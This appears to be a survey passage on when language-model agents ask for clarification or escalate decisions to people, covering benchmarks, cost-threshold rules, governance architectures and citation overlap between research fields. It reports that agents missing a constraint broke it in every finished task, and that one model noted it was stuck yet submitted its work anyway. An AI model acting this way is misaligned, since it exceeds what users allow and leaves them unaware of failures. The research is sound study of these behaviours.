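| Always Ask | Never searches; asks about the most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search Once Then Ask | Works until it is stuck, searches once, then asks | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Random-order Ask | Never searches; asks in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from properly weighing searching, working and asking for each task. Coordinating the tasks adds only about 1% on average in sets this small, though it prevents some bad cases. The gain grows with the number of tasks, and with 48 tasks coordination saved 12.1% compared with the singleton policy. The coordinating policy needs to know how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues gave it a figure that was 0.2 too low, the singleton policy did slightly better.

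### The supplier case study

Wang and colleagues then had language models carry out the tasks. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver within a time limit the agent didn't know. Its independent work was to extract the current quotes from a list that also contained outdated ones and calculate the full cost of each purchase. A search returned six documents. If the search succeeded, one document contained the time limit and the others were decoys, such as drafts and the requirements of other purchases.

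A script stood in for the human and always returned the correct time limit. The model gpt-6.1-sol carried out every step, but the policies determined when each agent searched, worked or asked. Each row of the table gives average costs over ten sets of four tasks.

| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise | Singleton | Always Ask | Search Once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
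| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The bottom row shows why coordination can help. A first search succeeds 24% of the time. For a single agent with nothing else to do, success avoids a penalty of 0.5 for the answer and 1 for each of four periods of waiting. A search is therefore worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than the 1.5 penalty for searching, so the singleton policy never searches in this setting. If a second agent is also stuck, a successful search saves that agent four periods as well, which raises the value of the search to 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, more than the penalty. The pairwise policy made 3.6 searches per set and asked 3.0 questions instead of 4.0.

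The average saving in this row was 11.2% per set, with a standard deviation of 27.2%. With only ten sets, the true saving could easily be zero. The result is consistent with the simulation's prediction of 9.4%, but most of the evidence for coordination comes from the simulation. The agents made no errors in 640 supplier choices and recognised every search that succeeded, so the steps were within the model's ability. The study doesn't test whether a language model asks at the right moment, or how a real manager would respond to its questions.

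The agents in this model also never act on a guess. A task waits until a search succeeds or the person answers, whereas Friday could take a decision back and make it alone if its user was silent for too long. Waiting probably leads to too many questions in software work, where an agent can often guess and correct the guess later. Wang and colleagues list guessing, with rework if the guess is wrong, as a future extension.

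### How often language models notice a gap

Language models that decide for themselves when to ask for clarification often fail to notice what information they lack. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 software and database tasks by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. Agents could question a simulated colleague, who gave the missing information only if a question was about one of the gaps. The results below are for the software tasks, which an agent passes if it succeeds at least once in three attempts.

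| Model | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap | Tasks passed | Passed with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 1.3% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 47.5% | 5.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 9.4% | 69.1% |

The pass rates understate the models' judgement, because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass it. Tasks had 3.8 gaps on average, so an agent with an 80% chance of finding each gap could pass only about 43% of tasks in a single attempt. The share of gaps found is a better measure, but it is also low.

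Many gaps became apparent only during the work. In database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, compared with 11% when it had only the task description. The model didn't always ask when it noticed a problem. In 45% of one category of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and the text it sees. They wrote versions of 48 tasks in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Across these versions, the agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one harness and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

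Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task.

| What is missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Both | Both, if questions had got answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
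| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A missing constraint, such as a rule about which files the agent may read, is the most troubling case. The agents finished as many tasks as with full information, but every finished task broke a rule. The estimated gain of 3.2 percentage points implies that they asked in only about 4% of these runs. Asking would have been valuable, but an agent that doesn't suspect a rule exists will calculate that asking about it is worth nothing. It seems unfair to blame the agent entirely, since users who care about a limit are also responsible for stating it.

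Agents do much better when they ask clarifying questions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs worth at least $4,000 each. They instructed agents to question a simulated client before writing any code, so the test measures how much questions help, not whether agents choose to ask them. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without questions, 49% with them, and 75% when it had all the requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same three conditions.

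The strongest model in this test, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks after asking questions. The agents also misunderstood some of the client's answers. When Li and colleagues tested their understanding, the nine agents were wrong about 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model. This error doesn't arise when a person takes over the whole decision, because they don't have to explain it to the agent.

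### Whether training changes when agents ask

Anthropic says it is trying to avoid both too many pauses and too few. Users gain little from letting an agent work alone if it asks about everything, but an agent that never asks may misread what they wanted. During training, Anthropic puts its model Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Anthropic's written training principles also favour "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed".

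Anthropic reports that on complex tasks Claude checks in with users about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Anthropic presents this as a sign of the training's effect, but it compares two kinds of task rather than the model before and after training. Complex tasks presumably contain more gaps, so a model without this training might also ask more often.

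Instructions can change how often a model asks for clarification, but not reliably. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues gave models either complete or shortened descriptions of software problems, with one of three instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask a question for 44% of the shortened descriptions when the instruction said only that it could ask if anything was unclear, and for 18% when the instruction stressed that questions were critical to success. The same change raised DeepSeek-v2's rate of failing to ask from 31% to 94%, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three instructions. These models are now old, but the results suggest that adding a sentence to the instructions is a poor substitute for training.

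Trinh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on training. They trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, it found more gaps, asked better-aimed questions and passed more tasks in a test set of 30. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, so it probably learned something more general than a list of typical gaps.

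The rewards also determine when a question is worth the person's attention. In a task with four gaps, a useful question adds 0.3 to the reward immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a useless one subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a useful answer is above about 15%. This threshold may suit a patient colleague, but someone who supervises ten agents would probably want a higher one. The simulated colleague was never busy, so training did not reward the model for recognizing when an answer would be slow or when it could keep working in the meantime.

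## Escalation rules in language-model agents

An agent that escalates, unlike one that asks for clarification, hands over the whole decision. It therefore has to consider how likely it is to be wrong, the drawbacks of escalating, and how good the other party's decision will be.

### A threshold from two costs

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies an agent that makes a yes-or-no prediction and then either acts on it or passes the case to a person. A wrong action costs c_w, the person's labour costs c_ℓ, and a correct action costs nothing. The agent should escalate when p, the chance that its prediction is right, is below 1 − c_ℓ/c_w. This is Chow's rule with c_ℓ/c_w as the rejection cost, and it assumes that the person is always right. If an error costs 50 and the labour costs 5, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of error is above 10%.

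If the person gets 8% of the cases wrong, each escalation costs an average of 5 + 0.08 × 50 = 9, and the threshold rises to 9/50 = 18%. An agent with a 15% chance of error should then act, although it would escalate under the simpler rule. The 8% must be the person's error rate on the escalated cases, which are probably harder than average.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that any constant bias in the agent's estimate of p raises the expected cost. In the example with a 10% threshold, an agent that overstates its chance of being right by 5 percentage points escalates only when its true chance of error is above 15%.

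### What eight models did

One study tested eight language models from four families on recorded decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved an application, whether crowd workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher.

In most runs, the prompt included a hint stating how accurate a simple prediction would be, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. Because the hint supplied the accuracy, the researchers could measure how willing a model was to take a given risk, separately from how accurate it believed it was. They fitted a line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column of the table shows the result of applying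 the cost rule to that accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, if labour costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite value |

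The prompts in this part of the study did not say how bad an error would be, so none of these thresholds is wrong. They in effect reflect different assumptions about this. The differences still matter to a company that replaces GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano and keeps the same prompt, because its staff would receive many more cases. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the models' estimates of their own accuracy by removing the accuracy hint and finding which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). Their self-estimates averaged 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%.

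GPT-5-mini's inferred confidence averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 percentage points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments. The measure is indirect, because the models were not asked for a probability. If a model's escalation rate hardly changes with the stated accuracy, a small change in the rate produces a large change in its inferred confidence.

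The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so the correct threshold is 75%. They also let the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
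| Hint, stated costs and longer reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Longer reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated less often, so its choices were no better. Stating the costs helped only when Qwen could also reason at length.

Further training had the largest effect. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the relative cost of an error, and compared the result with 1. The model then chose correctly in nearly every test, including those on film ratings, which it had not seen in training. Its only mistake was on a case where the two costs were equal.

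This result is less impressive than it sounds because the hint gave the model the probability, leaving it only to multiply and compare. Without the hint, the trained model made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. When an error was treated as four times as bad as escalating, the score fell to between 48% and 68%. A rough guess is good enough when an error is 50 times as bad, since the agent should then act only if its chance of being right is above 98%, but not when an error is four times as bad and the threshold is 75%. The training taught Qwen to apply the rule but not to judge its own accuracy, and most deployed agents get no such hint.

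The study also can't show whether escalating would have improved the decisions, because it counts the recorded outcome as the correct answer and assumes that the person would have given it. That assumption is implausible for hotel bookings, where the answer depends on what the guest did later, which a hotel clerk would also have had to guess.

### Escalating partway through an answer

An agent can also escalate while it is still working. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, describes a small model that keeps estimating whether its answer will turn out to be right and can hand the task to a larger model at any point. The larger model is right with probability q, escalation costs γ, and a wrong final answer costs L. Once the small model has finished its answer, it should escalate if its chance of being right is below:

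q − γ/L

With q = 0.92, γ = 5 and L = 50, this is 0.82, which is equivalent to the 18% threshold in the example of the fallible person.

The small model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token provides evidence about whether the answer will succeed, such as how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. Shaikh uses past runs to learn how common each kind of evidence is in successful and failed answers, and updates the estimated chance of success by Bayes' rule. Suppose that chance starts at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the next piece of evidence is twice as common in failed answers as in successful ones, the odds halve and the chance falls to 43%. Another piece like it lowers the chance to 27%.

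Deciding when to stop is harder than updating the estimate, because waiting for another token costs a little computing but may make an escalation unnecessary. If V_t(b) is the lowest expected future cost at token t when the estimated chance of success is b, and κ is the cost of one more token, then:

V_t(b) = min{ γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(b′)] }

At each token, the agent can either escalate now or write one more token, get a new estimate b′ and choose again. A computer finds the best choice by working backwards from the last token. Shaikh proves that the best policy at each token is a threshold on b, though the threshold can rise or fall as the answer gets longer.

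In Shaikh's simulation, answers are 40 tokens long and the larger model is right 90% of the time. The penalties are 0.002 per token, 0.15 for escalating and 1 for an error. A simple rule compares escalating now with finishing the answer, without accounting for what might be learned from later tokens. It escalates when the small model's chance of being right is below a threshold. The threshold starts at 83%, well above the small model's initial 60%, so the rule escalates 62% of the tasks at the first token.

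Escalating has an expected loss of 0.25, including the larger model's errors, so it is worth generating several more tokens to find out whether escalation is needed. The optimal thresholds are therefore only 2% to 8% for most of the answer. They jump to 75% at the last token, when no more evidence can arrive.

The table shows the results for 40,000 simulated tasks. Total cost is the computing cost plus the share of wrong answers.

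| Policy | Accuracy | Computing cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Larger model only | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Simple rule at every token | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Finish the answer, then decide | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Optimal thresholds | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The optimal thresholds are barely better than a well-chosen constant threshold, but they do not need tuning by trial and error. The accuracy above 90% is misleading because it results from simulating a larger model that does equally well on easy and hard tasks, and Shaikh tells readers to disregard the figure.

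Accurate estimates matter more than the choice between these two policies. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing answers look like successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though only escalation could fix those failures.

### The test on real models

Shaikh then tried the method on 257 programming tasks with automatic tests, using two versions of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. At the start of an answer, the estimate ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 51% of the time, which is close to chance. By the end, it did so 76% of the time.

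With a constant threshold of 50%, the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average after generating 29% of its answer. The pair solved 74.7% of the tasks. Handing over the same share at random would have solved about 69%, so the estimate was useful.

Letting the small model finish every answer before deciding whether to escalate gave almost the same accuracy as early escalation, but used 41% more tokens than the small model alone. Early escalation used 2% fewer. However, this comparison counts tokens from both models equally. If compute per token is proportional to model size, early escalation gains its extra accuracy by using roughly 1.9 times as much compute as the small model alone, and deciding at the end uses about 2.9 times as much.

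The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, and it must have solved 154 of the 160 that the small one got right. Putting its average success rate of 81% into Shaikh's formula therefore gives the wrong threshold. If escalating is a tenth as bad as an error, the formula gives 71%, but the best threshold is about 77%, because the larger model almost never fails a task that the small one can solve. If escalating is four tenths as bad, the formula gives 41% and the best threshold is about 26%. These corrections assume that the token evidence predicts the larger model's success only through the small one's chance of success.

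The test used a constant threshold, so it provides no evidence about the optimal thresholds. It involved one pair of models, one set of tasks and one run. Shaikh had predicted that the method would beat both a system that decides after the answer and a system that picks a model before work starts. He counts this prediction as confirmed, but the test included only the first comparison. The test also did not cover the handover. In the full design, the larger model receives the small one's partial work as text, but here it attempted every task from the beginning.

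### Rules for production systems

Designers of production systems often replace the cost comparison with a list of conditions. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) has an agent escalate if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend on its own. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Microsoft's Agent Framework also supports escalation when confidence is below a threshold.

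Roitman's rule combines the uncertainty rule with something close to the serious-harm rule from before 2002, and adds a spending limit. It is easy to check, but it doesn't weigh the conditions against each other. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it should send a routine email. If a mistaken email counts as a loss of 50 and taking a person's time as a loss of 5, the expected loss from sending is only 0.05, yet the agent must escalate because nobody can unsend an email. The fixed condition on irreversible actions does protect against overconfidence, as the Friday users' prohibitions did. A list of irreversible actions that could do serious damage would keep most of that protection and interrupt people less.

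*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a control system that can interrupt an agent at any stage from planning to recording the result. Its "Escalate" operation saves the agent's state, sends the decision to a person, a more authorised agent or another workflow, and suspends the agent until a response arrives. The person can approve the proposed action, refuse it, change it, or let the agent continue with fewer permissions.

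Tallam proposes keeping the share of escalated actions within a target range, because too few escalations let consequential actions through without review and too many exhaust the reviewers. The range depends on the organisation's policy. An organisation could start from the share of actions whose chance of error is above the cost rule's threshold.

### When nobody answers

Tallam's system can also hold up an agent with "Pause", which can have a time limit, or "Defer", which waits for something like a security check to finish and has a deadline. "Escalate" has no time limit or deadline. When a deferral reaches its deadline, the system often escalates, so the agent can end up waiting indefinitely.

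Roitman's sample code also sets no limit on the wait for a person's approval, though it gives each tool call 30 seconds. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of the five harnesses it tested wait indefinitely. It argues against a time limit because the program would then be answering for the person. That worry is reasonable, but an unlimited wait still blocks the action and stalls the task. The paper also lists the option of sending a single reminder, which helps only if someone sees it.

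Other designs do set a time limit. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), each approval request has a deadline, after which the system applies a safe default defined by the organisation's policy. In *Faramesh* (2026), an expired time limit or new information can also settle a suspended action.

A fixed default can be wrong, however. Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of 50 and failing to take a right one causes a loss of 40. If the action has a 70% chance of being right, the expected loss is 15 for acting at the deadline and 28 for refusing. If the chance is 40%, the expected loss is 30 for acting and 16 for refusing. No single default for this type of action suits both cases, so the system would do better to use the agent's latest estimate, if that estimate is reasonably accurate.

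An approval can also arrive too late to be useful. Suppose an agent asks at nine o'clock to pay a refund, a colleague pays it at noon, and the manager approves the agent's request at five. Under *Faramesh*, approval only makes the system check the action again, so it can stop the second payment if it has a record of the first. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) instead restores the action from a saved copy and resumes where it stopped, so it would make the approved payment even though the refund has already been paid.

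### Response time, taking a decision back and other people's time

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule has no term for response time. Shaikh includes delay in the fixed cost γ and assumes that the larger model always answers. *Agent-First Tool API* comes closest to representing a person who responds slowly, because it gives the agent an estimated wait and lets it do other work or plan an alternative in the meantime.

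An agent could use the estimated wait to decide whether to escalate, since a long wait can outweigh the benefit of a better decision, as in the radiologist example. The interface supplies the estimate but leaves this comparison to the agent.

In *AgentCollab* (2026), control returns to the original agent. A small model checks its own progress, and when it is stuck, a larger model takes over for a limited stretch of work. If the small model keeps getting stuck, the larger one gets longer stretches, up to a maximum. The handovers follow a planned sequence, but the return depends on a computing budget, not on whether the larger model has been slow to respond. A deadline with a default answer also takes the decision away from a person who doesn't respond, though the policy sets that answer, not the agent.

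To take a decision back safely, an agent must cancel its request, because a late approval could otherwise trigger an action that the agent has already replaced. The harness rules in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* cover the case where someone stops the agent. The program then withdraws all open requests, rejects later answers and tells the model that nobody refused them. An agent that gave up waiting for an answer would need the same mechanism. Tallam's "Rollback" instead reverses actions that the agent has already completed, where possible.

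None of these mechanisms includes a penalty for keeping other people waiting, whereas Friday's planner did for colleagues in a meeting room. Shaikh's γ could include an average delay, but that average would be the same for a request made at ten in the morning and one made at six in the evening, when the only approver has gone home. If the penalty is 0.2 for each minute of delay and 50 for an error, a 15-hour wait adds a penalty of 180, more than three times that of the error the escalation was meant to prevent.

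Better escalation rules would need data on how people respond. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes to record how long a person takes to acknowledge a handover, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. Separating acknowledgement from control is useful because a supervisor might click on an alert after one minute but need another ten to understand the case. The agent should then plan for an eleven-minute wait.

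## How far the later work draws on the multi-agent literature

Since 2025, several researchers on multi-agent systems have complained that the people who build language-model agents ignore what earlier agent researchers learned. The complaint covers topics from communication protocols to voting rules, and when to hand over a decision is a small part of it.

### What the critics allege

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, objects mainly to the terminology. In his view, "agentic AI" is a new label for what researchers have called intelligent agents since the 1990s, and people who adopt it tend to overlook decades of work. He wants developers to reuse existing agent platform standards, agent communication languages, and methods for coordination, negotiation and trust. He grants that many people in industry use the established terms correctly.

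Botti defends Wooldridge and Jennings's (1995) definition of an agent, under which an autonomous agent makes its own decisions without direct human supervision. A developer would not learn from this definition alone that an agent's autonomy can vary, or that an agent should sometimes ask a human.

Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, argue that developers optimise single agents and neglect how agents affect one another. They list ten concepts that newer systems could borrow, including explicit goals, norms, negotiation and reputation, but not adjustable autonomy. They prefer an agent that asks for help to one that takes a wrong action that other agents then build on, but they write that "the user will be prompted and can solve the issue right away". Scerri and colleagues developed transfer-of-control strategies because users often did not answer right away. Researchers within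 the multi-agent field can therefore overlook that finding too.

Dignum and Dignum also accept part of the blame, acknowledging that the community around the Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems conference (AAMAS) has "failed to communicate and leverage their own work".

Mirsky and colleagues apply the charge directly to handovers. Their chapter in a report by the AAMAS community describes five challenges, including managing authority. They call the decisions this involves "established problems in adjustable autonomy" and cite three works in support: a 2002 conference paper by Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, the 2009 paper by Schurr, Marecki and Tambe on time-critical domains, and a 2025 article by Mirsky about machines that disobey.

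The 2002 model left open what to do when a user answers wrongly or has ten questions waiting. Mirsky and colleagues propose that transfer-of-control strategies could govern when a language-model agent acts, requests information, seeks permission or returns control, but only if the models behind those strategies also represent uncertain tool results, permissions, whether an action is reversible, and whether a person is available. They do not test these proposals, and they warn that a guarantee proved for one model may fail when an agent misreads an instruction or a tool has an unexpected effect.

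They also point to *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025), a position paper by La Malfa and colleagues, including Wooldridge, as another call to reconnect the two fields. It appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, so at least some of the criticism has reached a venue that machine-learning researchers read.

The critics work in the field that they say others neglect. Mirsky and colleagues' chapter has ten authors, and at least 36 of the 158 works it cites are by one or more of them, which is not unusual for a community report. The critics benefit if more people read and cite the older work. That does not make their complaint wrong, and they are also the people most likely to notice when someone overlooks that work.

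### What four papers on learning to defer cite

None of these critics counts citations, so this section checks the citations in four papers that introduced or established learning to defer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017; formally published in 2018) cites 35 works, *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) cites 15, and *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) cites 23. For Mozannar and Sontag, the check covers the works they discuss in their related-work section.

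The table shows whether each paper cites Chow, Sheridan, Horvitz, or the Electric Elves researchers Scerri and Tambe. Chow worked out the reject option, and Sheridan co-published a ten-level scale of automation in 1978.

| Paper | Chow | Sheridan | Horvitz | Scerri or Tambe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | Yes, 1957 and 1970 | No | No | No |
| Raghu and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
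| Wilder and colleagues | No | No | Yes, including papers from 2007 and 2012 | No |
| Mozannar and Sontag, related work | Yes, 1970 | No | Yes, as a co-author of the paper by Wilder and colleagues | No |

None of the four discussions of related work uses the phrases "adjustable autonomy", "transfer of control" or "mixed-initiative". This fits the charge that later work neglects the earlier literature, but it is weak evidence that the charge holds in general. The four papers are not a random sample, and even if they were, finding no mention in four would be consistent with up to about half of all such papers mentioning the earlier work. The papers also predate today's language-model agents, whose developers are the main target of the criticism. A fair test would use a random sample of recent papers on approval and escalation. If none of 50 cited the older work, the share of all such papers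 citing it would probably be below 6%.

Citation is also an imperfect measure of influence, because authors leave out relevant work they know about, either for lack of space or because another citation will do. The AAMAS chapter, for example, does not cite the 2016 model of a car that has to get its driver to take over, although that model deals with exactly the kind of handover under discussion and Shlomo Zilberstein co-wrote both.

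### Overlooked work inside machine learning

The four papers also omit work much closer to their own subject. Raghu and colleagues cite neither Chow nor Madras and colleagues, who had posted their paper 16 months earlier. They write that the research community treats automation as a question of whether an algorithm predicts better than a person, and so implicitly assumes that it will automate every case or none. That may have been a fair description of machine learning in medicine, but for four decades the ten-level scale used by human-factors researchers had included arrangements between full human control and full automation.

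Unlike the scale, their paper includes an estimate, for each photograph of a patient's retina, of how likely the algorithm and the doctors are to be wrong. In their data, the error rate was about 5.5% for doctors, 4% for the algorithm and 3.5% when the system divided the photographs between them. They could have cited Sheridan and still made this contribution.

The work of Wilder and colleagues is a clearer case of duplication. They state that, to their knowledge, they are the first to train a model together with the rule that decides which cases go to a person. This seems to be a mistake, because Madras and colleagues, whom they do not cite, had already described a way to do this.

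The resemblance extends to the formula. Let q be the weight that the system puts on passing a case to the person, c the penalty for asking, and ℓ the loss from an answer. The most direct loss function that Wilder and colleagues wrote down, in the version where the system simply adopts the person's answer, is:

(1 − q) · ℓ(machine's answer) + q · ℓ(person's answer) + c · q

Madras and colleagues had used the same expression in different notation. Wilder and colleagues found that training with it was often unstable, so they replaced it with a single loss on a blend of the two answers, weighted by 1 − q and q. Later that year, Mozannar and Sontag traced the loss Wilder and colleagues used back to Madras and colleagues.

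This looks like independent rediscovery within one field in under three years. It is easy to explain, because anyone who wants to train a system that sometimes uses a person's answer will naturally weight the two losses by how often the system uses each. Researchers who can miss a directly competing paper from their own field could also miss an 18-year-old paper about meetings without any special disregard for multi-agent research.

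Mozannar and Sontag were more thorough. They discuss selective classification, the three other papers in the table, and Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues' work on switching between drivers. But they date the study of the reject option from Chow's 1970 paper, which is 13 years too late.

### Neglect in the other direction

The AAMAS chapter does not cite any papers on learning to defer either, and none of its 158 references is by Chow. The reference lists of Madras and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues and Wilder and colleagues contain 73 entries altogether. Only one of these, a 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also appears in the list of Mirsky and colleagues. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine works with a person towards a goal that only the person knows at the start.

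The overlap was bound to be small, because the chapter covers deception, argument and teaching as well as handovers, and many of the 73 entries concern medicine or the training of neural networks. But Madras and colleagues describe their framework as one for multi-agent decision-making, and Mirsky and colleagues write about when an agent should transfer control to a person, so each group would have found the other's subject relevant.

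The omission particularly weakens the chapter's argument about how systems acquire models of people. Mirsky and colleagues concede that designers of the older systems had to build these models by hand, and they hope that language models will now help to supply the knowledge. The chapter could have mentioned, given that its subject is work others have overlooked, that machine-learning researchers had already obtained part of this knowledge by learning an expert's errors from past answers.

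### Horvitz, Kamar and a borrowed method

Eric Horvitz wrote about this kind of decision in both periods. His work on email alerts and on LookOut dates from 1999. In 2007 he and Tim Paek published a paper on when an automated telephone system should transfer a caller to a human receptionist. The caller waits on hold much as colleagues wait in a meeting room. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper with Wilder and Ece Kamar.

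Kamar's publications link the two fields even more closely. She presented three papers' worth of relevant work at AAMAS. The 2009 work was on when it is worthwhile for one member of a team to help another, and the 2011 work, with Horvitz, was on when to remind someone of something. In 2012 she, Severin Hacker and Horvitz published a method for combining human and machine judgements in crowdsourcing. Wilder and colleagues took a method and part of their data from the 2012 paper.

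The method uses the same value-of-information calculation as an agent deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. It estimates the probability that each possible answer is correct, the probability that a person would give each answer, and how the machine should update its estimate after the person answers. The machine can therefore overrule the person, which a system that simply defers cannot do.

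Suppose a program assigns a 92% probability to a galaxy being spiral and not elliptical, and a volunteer is right 90% of the time. If she says the galaxy is elliptical, the probability of a spiral is still 56%, so the program would keep its answer. It should therefore not ask her, even if asking carries no penalty.

Wilder and colleagues compared this approach, which trains each estimate separately, with a version that trains them all together to improve the final decision. The table shows how much joint training lowered the total loss, averaged over different penalties for asking.

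| Task | Model | Average reduction in loss from joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying galaxies | One layer | 38.9% |
| Classifying galaxies | Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% |
| Finding cancer in lymph nodes | One layer | 4.5% |
| Finding cancer in lymph nodes | Two layers, 50 units | 0.03% |

Joint training, the main addition in 2020, helped a lot when the model was very simple. In the last row it made almost no difference, and the AAMAS paper's approach did just as well once it used modern neural networks. The cancer results come from only 127 images, so small differences there mean little. Still, this is direct evidence that one strand of machine-learning work on deferral draws on the multi-agent literature and fully credits it.

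The later work draws on a different strand of the literature from the one the critics have in mind. The 2012 paper concerns volunteers who label galaxies, and the 2020 formulation has no term for a person who fails to reply. Wilder and colleagues name "different levels of human initiative and machine autonomy" as a subject for future work. Horvitz had published his principles for systems in which a person and a program share the initiative 21 years earlier.

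The link also depends heavily on two people, Horvitz and Kamar. The 2007 and 2012 papers are their own work, and neither Madras and colleagues nor Raghu and colleagues cite anything by either of them. Wilder was at Harvard and did the research as an intern at Microsoft, where Horvitz and Kamar worked. Many ideas probably move between fields through internships and doctoral supervision, which reference lists seldom record.

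Mirsky and colleagues cite Kamar's papers from 2009 and 2011 and Horvitz's principles from 1999. They do not cite Kamar's or Horvitz's work from 2012 or 2020, in which machine-learning researchers used a method from Mirsky and colleagues' own conference.

At least some later machine-learning research cites the earlier work. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, a 2025 paper, cites the 2007 and 2012 papers alongside recent work on deferral. It also cites a 1963 article by Nehemiah Jordan in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*.

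### Could later researchers have got there alone?

The two fields may overlap because both apply decision theory, which was a standard subject well before 1999. Chow's rule minimises expected loss. Horvitz compared expected utilities, Scerri and colleagues built on that comparison, and Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz calculated the value of information. If the machine always adopts the person's answer, the value-of-information method reduces to the rule Q_H − C > Q_A, which someone could derive quickly without knowing about Friday.

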